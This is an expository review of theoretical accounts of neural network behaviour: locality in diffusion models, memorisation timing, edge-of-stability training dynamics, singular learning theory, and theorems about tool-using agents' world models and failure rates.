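Generated images often contain well-formed letters that don't spell words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, traced this to networks that denoise each symbol using mainly information from that symbol.

One of their data sets had pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two and the bottom two had the same sum, such as 2 and 9 above 7 and 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule, so digits chosen independently would obey it 6.7% of the time. The researchers trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on 470 of the valid combinations and held out the other 200. By the end of training, 20.6% of the U-Net's pictures and about 90% of the transformer's obeyed the rule, but the transformer had mostly memorised the training combinations.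 Fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a valid combination that was not in the training data.

In a second data set, every picture had an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. With 16 brackets per picture, about half of the pictures a U-Net generated followed this rule, the same share as if the brackets had been chosen at random.

Lu and colleagues measured how locally a network works by calculating how strongly its output for one digit depended on the input in the same region, as a share of its dependence on the whole picture. The share stayed above 0.75 in the U-Net throughout training. In the transformer, it started high and fell as accuracy rose. Both networks could in principle use the whole picture, so their architecture did not force them to work locally. They learned to do so because one bracket gives no information about any other single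 bracket, one digit gives very little about another, and the rule can be seen only from all the symbols together. For a simple two-layer network, the researchers analysed mathematically how training leads it to learn each symbol's distribution separately.

These rules are harder to learn than spelling. In English, a "q" makes a "u" likely next, so a network improves as soon as it uses slightly more than one letter of context. The experiments therefore show how garbled words can arise, but they don't measure how often commercial generators produce them.

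### Predicting an image pixel by pixel

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli went further and predicted the pictures themselves. They argue that two properties of convolutional networks prevent them from learning the perfect solution, which would only copy training images. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input around it. The second is equivariance to shifts, which means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

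They then worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the noisy patch $P$ around that pixel with every patch $P_j$ from every training image, at every position. Its estimate is an average of the patches' central pixels $c_j$, in which closer matches count for more:

$$\hat x_0=\sum_j w_j c_j,\qquad w_j\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert P-\alpha P_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

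Here $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are the amounts of picture and noise. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and only two training patches are close, with squared distances of 0.5 and 1.5. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first has a white centre (1) and the second has a black one (0), the estimate is 0.88.

An unrestricted ideal denoiser compares whole images, so all its pixels use the same weights and converge on the same training image. If it compares local patches instead, different parts of the picture can converge on different training images. The result is a mosaic of training patches that agree with their neighbours. The enormous number of possible mosaics accounts for novelty, while the reliance on local agreement accounts for a familiar type of error. If no patch is wide enough to cover a whole hand, a sixth finger beside the fifth can look right in every patch. Kamb and Ganguli attribute extra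 limbs to this effect, since the patches become small late in sampling.

The formula takes the training images, the starting noise and the patch size at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli estimate the patch sizes from trained networks, but the formula does not use the networks' weights. For convolutional networks trained on four collections of small images, the median $r^2$ between predicted and actual pictures was about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the theory predicted most of the variation between pixels in individual outputs, including errors.

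For a network with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture, the median fell to about 0.77 on one of these collections. That network's pictures were also more coherent than the mosaics. A theory based on locality would predict both differences. But 0.77 is still a fairly close match, perhaps because networks with attention also work largely locally, as in the digit experiments. Commercial generators are larger, use attention throughout and follow text prompts, so they are well outside the range where the formula has been accurate.

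The theory may also help explain why separately trained diffusion models can turn the same noise into the same new picture. Given the same noise, two convolutional networks with similar patch sizes and the same training data should make the same mosaic, including errors such as extra fingers. Locality may therefore be the common bias behind shared mistakes, at least in these networks.

### When memorisation begins

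Locality permanently restricts a convolutional network, but a flexible network could overcome it with enough training and begin to copy its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a diffusion model starts to generate good pictures after an amount of training that hardly depends on the number of training images. It starts to memorise later, after an amount of training that grows in proportion to that number.

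For instance, a model trained on 1,000 images might produce good pictures after 10,000 steps and begin copying its training images after 30,000. If it were trained on 10,000 images instead, good pictures should still appear after 10,000 steps, but copying should begin after about 300,000. The period in which the model produces good, original pictures would grow from 20,000 steps to about 290,000. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the model, memorisation does not occur however long training lasts.

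Bonnaire and colleagues found this pattern in U-Nets trained on photographs of faces, and derived it for a simplified network with fixed random features. In that network, as in the neural tangent kernel, training fits some patterns much faster than others. The network learns the broad structure of the data first, and the details that distinguish individual training images much later.

Whether a generator copies its training images depends on when its developers stop training, as well as on its architecture and loss. Images that aren't copies can still be wrong, as in the digit experiments, where the transformer first produced new pictures that broke the digit rule and then copies of training pictures that obeyed it. It produced almost no new pictures that obeyed the rule. The timing rule also treats the training images as separate examples, but web collections contain many copies of some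 pictures, and a generator may memorise those sooner.

### Breadth and precision

The five predictions differ in how many systems they cover and how much they specify.

| Prediction | Systems covered | What one must know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination bound | Any calibrated model of a distribution | How many facts appear once | A minimum error rate |
| Probability effect | Language models | How common each answer is | Which of two answers is more often right |
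| Mode interpolation | Diffusion models with separate peaks | Where the peaks are | Where errors fall, and which sampler makes more |
| Memorisation time | Diffusion models, tested on U-Nets | Number of images and one earlier measurement | When copying starts |
| Local theory | Convolutional diffusion models | All training images, starting noise and patch sizes | Individual pictures |

The bound ignores how a model works, so it covers the most systems but can't distinguish two models with the same data and calibration. It sets only a minimum error rate, so a base model with twice that rate is consistent with it. The local theory predicts a value for every pixel, so a single image can be evidence against it. It is less accurate for models with attention, which shows roughly where it stops applying, and it doesn't predict factual errors such as a wrong birthday.

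Nobody has yet derived one of these results from another. A possible starting point for linking them is that both the bound and the local theory concern models that go beyond their training examples. In the framework of Das and Srivastava, new statements are almost always false because nothing connects them with the old ones, whereas in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, new pictures are often good because each small part resembles something real. A more general theory would have to measure how far the parts of an example determine whether the whole is valid. The parts reveal almost nothing for a birthday, nearly everything for a texture, and something in between for a hand.

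## A general theory of training and its critics

Many of the errors described in the previous section arise because training leaves a network with an imperfect solution, such as fitting too smooth a curve or denoising each letter separately. A general theory of training might therefore connect them. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that such a theory is emerging and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". A rival approach, singular learning theory, has a similar aim but uses different mathematics. Sceptics doubt that either will explain much about the models people use.

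### What learning mechanics would describe

Learning mechanics would study how gradients move weights during training, much as classical mechanics studies how forces move objects through space. It tries to predict the typical values of totals and averages over many weights or examples, such as the loss. Older learning theory focused on worst-case guarantees, but real networks perform much better than those guarantees imply.

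Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple formulas describe some averages, as scaling laws do for the loss.
- Researchers can work out what some hyperparameters do. μP does this for width and the learning rate. Another rule concerns the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
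- Different networks and data sets have features in common, including similar representations.

The simplest solvable network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $w$, so its output depends only on their product $u=aw$. Suppose the correct product is $s$, the loss is $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$, and the weights start out small and equal. With very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

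The product barely changes at first, then grows quickly and levels off at its target, $s$. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 1.0 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4 and about 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. With suitable data and starting weights, a larger network without nonlinear functions learns many such products independently. It therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first and improves in steps. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

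Simon and colleagues want any theory of learning to state its limits. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and they accept this to keep the account of realistic networks simple.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction, or, in technical terms, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. To see why it matters, take a single weight at a distance $w$ from its best value, with loss $\tfrac12 Sw^2$ and sharpness $S$. The gradient is $Sw$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

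$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta S w_t=(1-\eta S)\,w_t$$

The weight approaches its best value only if $1-\eta S$ is between −1 and 1, which requires $S<2/\eta$. For a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness must therefore be below 200. If it is 150, each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and halves its distance from it. If it is 210, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it started. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each direction of curvature, so the sharpest direction determines whether training is stable.

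Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training usually reaches this threshold. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. As long as the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it tended to rise. In a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 200, and the weights began to swing more and more widely, as the formula predicts. The loss jumped about 215 steps later, but training did not collapse. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down between steps but continued to fall over long periods.

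The same pattern appeared in three standard image classifiers: a ResNet, a VGG network, and a VGG network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. It also appeared in a transformer trained on text. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the learning rate partway through training from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

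Staying below the threshold is possible but very slow. In one VGG network, the sharpness would have risen from about 6 to 2,228 if nothing had limited it. Training with a learning rate low enough to avoid the threshold would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

The sharpness may never reach the threshold in wide or shallow networks, or on easy tasks. With the usual loss for classification, the sharpness often falls at the end of training.

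### Why training does not collapse

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't explain how training recovers. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the recovery by adding the next term of the approximation, which allows the curvature to vary. A loss with two variables is enough to show how this works:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2}{\eta}+y\right)x^2-\alpha y$$

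We can think of this loss as a valley. The position across the valley is $x$, and $y$ is the amount by which the valley's curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. The constant $\alpha$ is positive, so the floor of the valley descends towards its sharper end. A step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12x_t^2\right)$$

While $x$ is small, $y$ rises steadily. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha$, the bracket in the second equation becomes negative, so the curvature starts to fall. When $y$ drops below zero, $x$ shrinks and the cycle starts again. The oscillation that would ruin training on a quadratic loss therefore pushes the weights back to a flatter part of the valley.

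Damian and colleagues derived equations of this form for general losses, and their predictions closely matched the training of real networks. Gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) extends the idea by calculating the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. This path can predict long stretches of training, but computing it is practical only for small networks on small data sets, and its predictions become less accurate at high learning rates.

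The derivation by Damian and colleagues assumes that sharpness tends to rise. Theorists have proved this for some networks without nonlinear functions, but Simon and colleagues say a quantitative explanation for realistic networks is still missing.

### The edge of stability in language models

Developers train commercial models on random batches of data, usually with Adam or a related optimiser, so the original law doesn't apply directly. With small batches, the ordinary sharpness may not settle at any particular value. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) cites research in which a different quantity, based on the curvature of the loss on individual batches, settles at $2/\eta$ under plain stochastic gradient descent.

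In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. They first corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because these make the simulation diverge at any learning rate, even though real training remains stable.

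After this correction, many of the models were training very close to the threshold. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at a rate 20% higher. The pattern disappeared when batches were small or when the learning rate became low enough, as it often does near the end of training. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was about ten times the estimated threshold, and rates this high gave a worse final loss. These results show where the law stops applying, as Simon and colleagues require of a good theory.

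There is less evidence for larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) examined saved versions of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. A related measure of sharpness fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. This confirms that sharpness rises in a larger model, but not that it levels off at the threshold.

Since the derivation uses only a loss and a learning rate, the law should also hold for diffusion models. If developers trained one by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, its sharpness should level off at about 200, provided it rises that far. Cohen and colleagues tested classification, simple regression and language modelling, but not diffusion, so this experiment would test whether the law's prediction holds for another kind of system.

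### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues divide the study of neural networks into three levels, which they liken to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, which describes training in equations. In mechanistic interpretability, the biology, researchers examine a trained network for features (meaningful patterns of activation) and circuits (the connected parts that use those features). The psychology is the study of how the model behaves.

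Suppose an image generator puts the ball on top of the cube. A psychological study would measure how often this happens and which wordings make it more likely. A biological study would look for the activations that represent "on" and trace how later layers use them. A study at the level of physics might examine when the model learns to distinguish "on" from other spatial relations during training, and how that depends on the data and the learning rate.

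Simon and colleagues expect the theory of training and interpretability research to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a single direction in a network's activations, or that only a few features are active for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It might also provide a precise definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. Without one, it is hard to settle questions such as whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars has one meaning or two.

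Interpretability research also gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, many language models develop induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. If "red cube" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "cube" the next time "red" appears. Theorists have since built simplified models of how these heads form.

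The analogy also suggests that a theory of training might explain little about behaviour. Physics applies to every atom in a cat but is little help in predicting where the cat will sleep. Likewise, a complete physics of training could fail to explain the misplaced ball if nobody worked out the steps between the weights and the picture.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Watanabe, describes a trained network by the shape of the loss around its weights. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's loss. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

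$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed settings run from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. The loss $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum, so $\lambda$ is 1/4. If ten weights each contribute their own $w^2$ to the loss, $\lambda$ is 5, and it stays at 5 if we add a thousand weights that don't affect the loss. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simple solution, however many weights the network has.

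This differs from sharpness, which depends only on the steepest direction. For a network with two weights, the losses $100w_1^2$ and $100w_1^2+100w_2^2$ both have a sharpness of 200, but $\lambda$ is 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second.

The coefficient matters most in Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, Bayesian learning prefers the solution with the lower $\lambda$ when two solutions fit equally well. When they don't, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lower value of

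$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a $\lambda$ of 10, and a complex one has a $\lambda$ of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution gains 100 from its better fit but loses about 368 because of its complexity, so the simple one wins. With 100,000 examples, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty about 461, so the complex one wins. The preference changes at about 43,000 examples. Singular learning theorists call such a switch a phase transition, and suggest that networks acquire new abilities through a series of them.

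*Math for AI safety* (2026) acknowledges that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to gradient descent. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, while real training produces just one set. The theory's formula for the preferred solution also doesn't include the learning rate $\eta$, so it could not predict the threshold $2/\eta$. Simon and colleagues nevertheless think singular learning theorists have the same goal as they do, and hope the two groups will share methods.

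Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ in networks that are too large to analyse by hand. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers make many small random changes to the trained weights while keeping them close to their original values. The estimate is the average increase in loss multiplied by a chosen constant. If the loss rises by 0.002 on average and the constant is 10,000, the estimate is 20.

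The best evidence so far comes from small transformers. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), changes in the estimate mark stages of learning, and a version limited to selected weights can distinguish attention heads with different known roles. Researchers have also applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers. But at this scale they had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against, and no standard for how far the random changes should go. They also had not shown that $\lambda$ adds anything to Fisher information, an older measure of how important each weight is.

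*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research in which $\lambda$ differed between models trained under different settings, even when their training losses were similar. Models with equal losses can fail in different ways, so measuring $\lambda$ as well as loss could be useful for comparing systems. Researchers would still need to show that a difference in $\lambda$ predicts a difference in errors.

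### Objections to a theory of training

Theorists have studied neural networks for decades without producing a general theory, and critics take this as a sign that one may not exist. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They add that the field has attracted many more researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they don't show that a general theory exists.

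Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but they expect "local theories" of particular parts of training to be useful in the meantime, as μP is for choosing the learning rate. Research on the edge of stability supports this reply, because a law found in small classifiers also held, with adjustments, in language models with hundreds of millions of weights.

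*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the online forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known and has had little practical benefit. The reviewer counts methods such as μP as the main exception, but says developers could also find them by experiment or with toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them train large language models. But according to the AI company Imbue's launch announcement for the paper by Simon and colleagues, developers now use μP in production-scale training of language models.

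Neither side names a model or gives a measurement. The best-documented practical benefit comes from an 18-billion-weight image generator, whose developers used μP to match expert tuning with a small fraction of the search compute. This evidence covers only one technique and does not come from a language model. Other parts of the programme, including the edge of stability, have not yet been shown to produce a comparable saving.

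The reviewer also argues that learning mechanics doesn't try to explain all of deep learning. It would not identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to check whether that network is safe. Simon and colleagues largely concede this when they leave mechanisms to biology and behaviour to psychology. They argue that a useful theory has to omit detail, as a map does. That is reasonable, but "a scientific theory of training" would describe their programme better than "a scientific theory of deep learning".

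Other critics think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. In a comment on the review, one reader argued that if sophisticated theories of learning still explain so little about the most advanced models, the important complexity probably lies in the data. The reviewer replied that researchers already knew in 2016 that data had to be part of any explanation, because networks can memorise random labels. The reviewer added that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner matters too.

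Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary, as Wolpert's formula also implies. Predicting a scaling exponent from measurements of text is an early example of combining them.

A final objection is that AI systems may develop a theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people to work with AI during a transition, and argue that people will need theories they can understand to oversee AI. The reviewer found this reply the weakest, mainly because of doubts that current theory is useful.

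### Which of the four questions it answers

Learning mechanics mainly explains how training proceeds, and the edge of stability is a good example. It gives a number that anyone can check, and it applies to several architectures without separate adjustments.

The results on what networks learn are much coarser. For example, when a network learns to sort pictures into three classes, its final representations tend to gather at the corners of an equilateral triangle, one for each class. This describes how the network arranges the classes, but not which parts of a picture it used to tell them apart. The programme also does little to explain why one architecture suits certain data better than another, although Simon and colleagues hope that solvable models will eventually explain the benefits of attention and other components.

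Learning mechanics aims to predict a model's average performance in use, not particular errors. It is also less developed for diffusion models and agents than for classifiers and language models. Simon and colleagues leave open whether solvable models can be extended to denoising diffusion and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Reinforcement learning is especially important for agents, because an agent's actions affect which data it sees next.

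## Theories of agents that act through tools

An agent's actions change what it reads next, so its behaviour depends on the environment as well as the model. A theory of agents has to describe both.

### The loop between model and environment

Suppose an agent tries to book a flight and receives a timeout error. On one website, timeouts happen only before the airline records the booking, so the agent should try again. On another, some requests time out after the airline has recorded them, so trying again can book a second seat. The model, its input and its response are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the booking already exists, which the agent can't see.

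Researchers call an environment with hidden facts like this partially observed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes one using hidden states $s$, observations $o$ and actions $a$. Each cycle has three steps:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim\Omega(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})$$

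The history $h_t$ contains all the observations and actions so far. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action based on that history. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\Omega$ gives the probability of each observation in that state. In the booking example, the two websites have different $P$ but can show the agent the same observation $o$.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes tool-using agents in much the same way, with a language model as the policy and tool calls as the actions. When the history no longer fits in the model's context window, the software truncates it, so an agent can also lose facts it once observed.

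The definition of a policy covers agents built on autoregressive, diffusion or multimodal models because it doesn't specify how the model produces an action. This makes it a natural starting point for a common theory.

### What a loop adds to a single transformer

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues asked whether one fixed transformer, allowed to write out intermediate steps, could reproduce the output of any Turing machine on inputs of any length.

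They proved that a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can't do this, even for ordinary arithmetic, because rounding eventually prevents it from telling some long inputs apart. Unlimited precision leaves another problem. In an input of $n$ tokens, changing one token before the last alters the transformer's final output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ depends on the network. With two layers, this limit is 500 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. A single digit can still change the answer to a sum, so the transformer can't keep a fixed margin of confidence in the right answer as inputs get longer.

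Qiao and colleagues then define an agent with two transformers, a memory and a few simple tools. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to stop and the other carries out a single step of the computation, which a tool writes to memory. For any Turing machine, they can construct such an agent that reproduces the machine's output.

The proof assumes that memory can grow without limit and that the transformers never make a mistake. It also constructs the transformers instead of training them, and a more complicated Turing machine requires wider transformers. The contrast with single transformers depends on how Turing completeness is defined, since earlier proofs showed that transformers are Turing complete in a weaker sense, which allows a different transformer for each maximum input length. It is still unknown whether one transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete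 without further assumptions.

The researchers also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Given $2+3\times4$, the agent picks the multiplication, the model computes 12, and a tool writes $2+12$ to memory for the next cycle. With 30 operators, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering in one request, depending on the model. Across all lengths, GLM4.5-air answered 72.92% of the problems correctly in one request and 83.38% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90.

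On short expressions, the agent sometimes only matched the single model or did worse. Each additional cycle adds a chance of error, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes that every step is correct.

### When an agent needs a world model

An agent that carries out long tasks might also need to predict what its actions will do. Researchers often call this ability a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model narrowly, as any estimate of the transition probabilities $P$ with a known limit on its error.

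They consider goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible policy would. Their theorem says that anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate every transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

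If $p$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for goals with up to 10,001.

In the proof, we infer the probability from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose a search tool returns a useful page 70% of the time. We ask the agent either to take action A and then get at most $k$ useful pages from ten searches, or to take action B and then get more than $k$. When $k$ is 6, the first option has a 35% chance of success, so a competent agent takes action B. When $k$ is 7, that chance rises to 62%, so the agent takes action A. The switch from B to A shows that the tool works about seven times in ten. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

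The theorem holds for any architecture or training method, but it assumes a simple environment. The number of states must be finite, the agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and the transition probabilities must never change. The agent must see the full state and always choose the same action in the same situation. Few websites meet these conditions. They change over time and hide most of their state, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

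Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not whether the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table with the right action for every situation would also meet the theorem's conditions. The result is still stronger than the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which supporters of world models often cite, because under that theorem a policy counts as a model of the environment even if it takes the same action in every state.

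### Agents that the theorem does not cover

Short-sighted agents are the clearest exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful world model from the choices of an agent that cares only about its next step, even if those choices are the best possible. For example, if one button works 90% of the time and another 60%, such an agent should press the first. It should do the same if the figures are 51% and 50%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities.

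An agent can also meet the condition without knowing about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error limit with 101 sub-goals and no failures is about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. An agent could therefore do well on all those goals and still treat the event as impossible, which matters if the event is a command that deletes the wrong folder.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partially observed environments, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. An agent can therefore do as well as possible by moving mostly at random, as long as its first action picks the more likely goal, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes,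 it would not need to know the hidden environment. In the booking example, an agent that aims for a confirmation page needs to know less than one that aims for exactly one booked seat.

The assumption of broad competence also becomes very demanding as goals get longer. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal deterministic policy without memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore examine an agent's knowledge of each transition separately. A web task often depends on a single step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product, so an agent may need accurate knowledge of that step but little knowledge of the rest of the site.

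Their error limit for a single transition is tighter than the older one when goals are short. For $p=0.7$, $\delta=0.1$ and 101 sub-goals, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the older limit. With 10,001 sub-goals it is still 0.026, and the older limit is tighter. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a login page whose behavior is already known, but it can't discover how an unfamiliar page behaves.

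These theorems come closest to a theory that covers every kind of agent. They concern what an agent must know, and don't predict which mistakes it will make.

### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, aims to explain perception and action together. It starts from a boundary called a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket $b$, the inside $i$ and the outside $e$ are statistically independent:

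$$p(i,e\mid b)=p(i\mid b)\,p(e\mid b)$$

For a tool-using agent, the inside could be its memory, the outside could be a website, and the Markov blanket could be the tool calls and replies that pass between them. The blanket doesn't fully separate the two if the language model was trained on text about the website, because its weights then contain information about the site that never passed through the tools.

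According to the principle, a system with a blanket behaves as if it were keeping a quantity called free energy low. For an observation $o$ and beliefs $q$ about the hidden state $s$,

$$F=-\ln p(o)+D\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)$$

The first term of the free energy is surprise, and the second measures how far the system's beliefs are from the correct ones. Perception improves the beliefs, while action changes what the system will observe. The principle treats a goal as an observation the agent expects to make. Suppose an agent's model gives a confirmation page a probability of 0.9 and an error page 0.1. The surprise is 0.11 for the confirmation page and 2.30 for the error page, so the agent can lower its surprise by trying again after an error.

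The main objection to the free energy principle is that it excludes too little. Its supporters argue in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. They also accept that the principle applies "vacuously" to some systems and reveals nothing interesting about them. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that experiments may be unable to prove the principle false because it is a mathematical one.

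Other critics argue that the free energy principle covers too little, because its mathematics requires conditions that brains may not meet. Aguilera and colleagues showed that a system can have few direct connections between its parts and still lack a Markov blanket. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) worked out when few connections do guarantee a blanket, for systems whose long-run behaviour follows a bell curve. Supporters reply in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that almost all systems have blankets once they are large enough. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) proposes blankets that can move, to account for things that exchange matter with their surroundings. But if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does little to distinguish agents from other things.

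Supporters answer the main objection by describing the principle as a method for building theories. Physicists use the principle of least action this way. That principle alone doesn't determine how a particular object moves, but a physicist can combine it with a formula for the object, derive the motion and test the result. A researcher could likewise specify an agent's beliefs and expected observations, then derive its tool calls. The defence is fair, but any prediction about errors would then come mainly from what the researcher specified. A general principle can't explain why a particular model expects the booking to have failed after a timeout.

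### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Measurements of how often agents finish their tasks offer a more direct route to prediction. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and one failure ruins the task. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

Raising reliability to 99.9% increases this to about 0.90, so a small improvement per step can make a large difference to a long task. The same model can measure task length in time instead of steps. If an agent completes half of all tasks of length $h$, it completes a share $2^{-t/h}$ of tasks of length $t$.

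METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length and calls it the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. In METR's 2025 analysis, cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, leading models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those taking more than four hours. A constant failure rate fits both figures. With a time horizon of one hour, the formula gives success rates of 95% at four minutes and 6% at four hours. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a curve of this kind describes METR's data well.

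If he is right, an agent with a one-hour time horizon should complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take just under one minute. But averages over many tasks are weak evidence for a constant failure rate within each task. Suppose an agent never fails at a step in half its tasks and fails at 2% of steps in the others. Its average failure rate at the first step is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it failed at 1% of steps in every task. The difference arises because the agent fails many of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are increasingly the easy ones.

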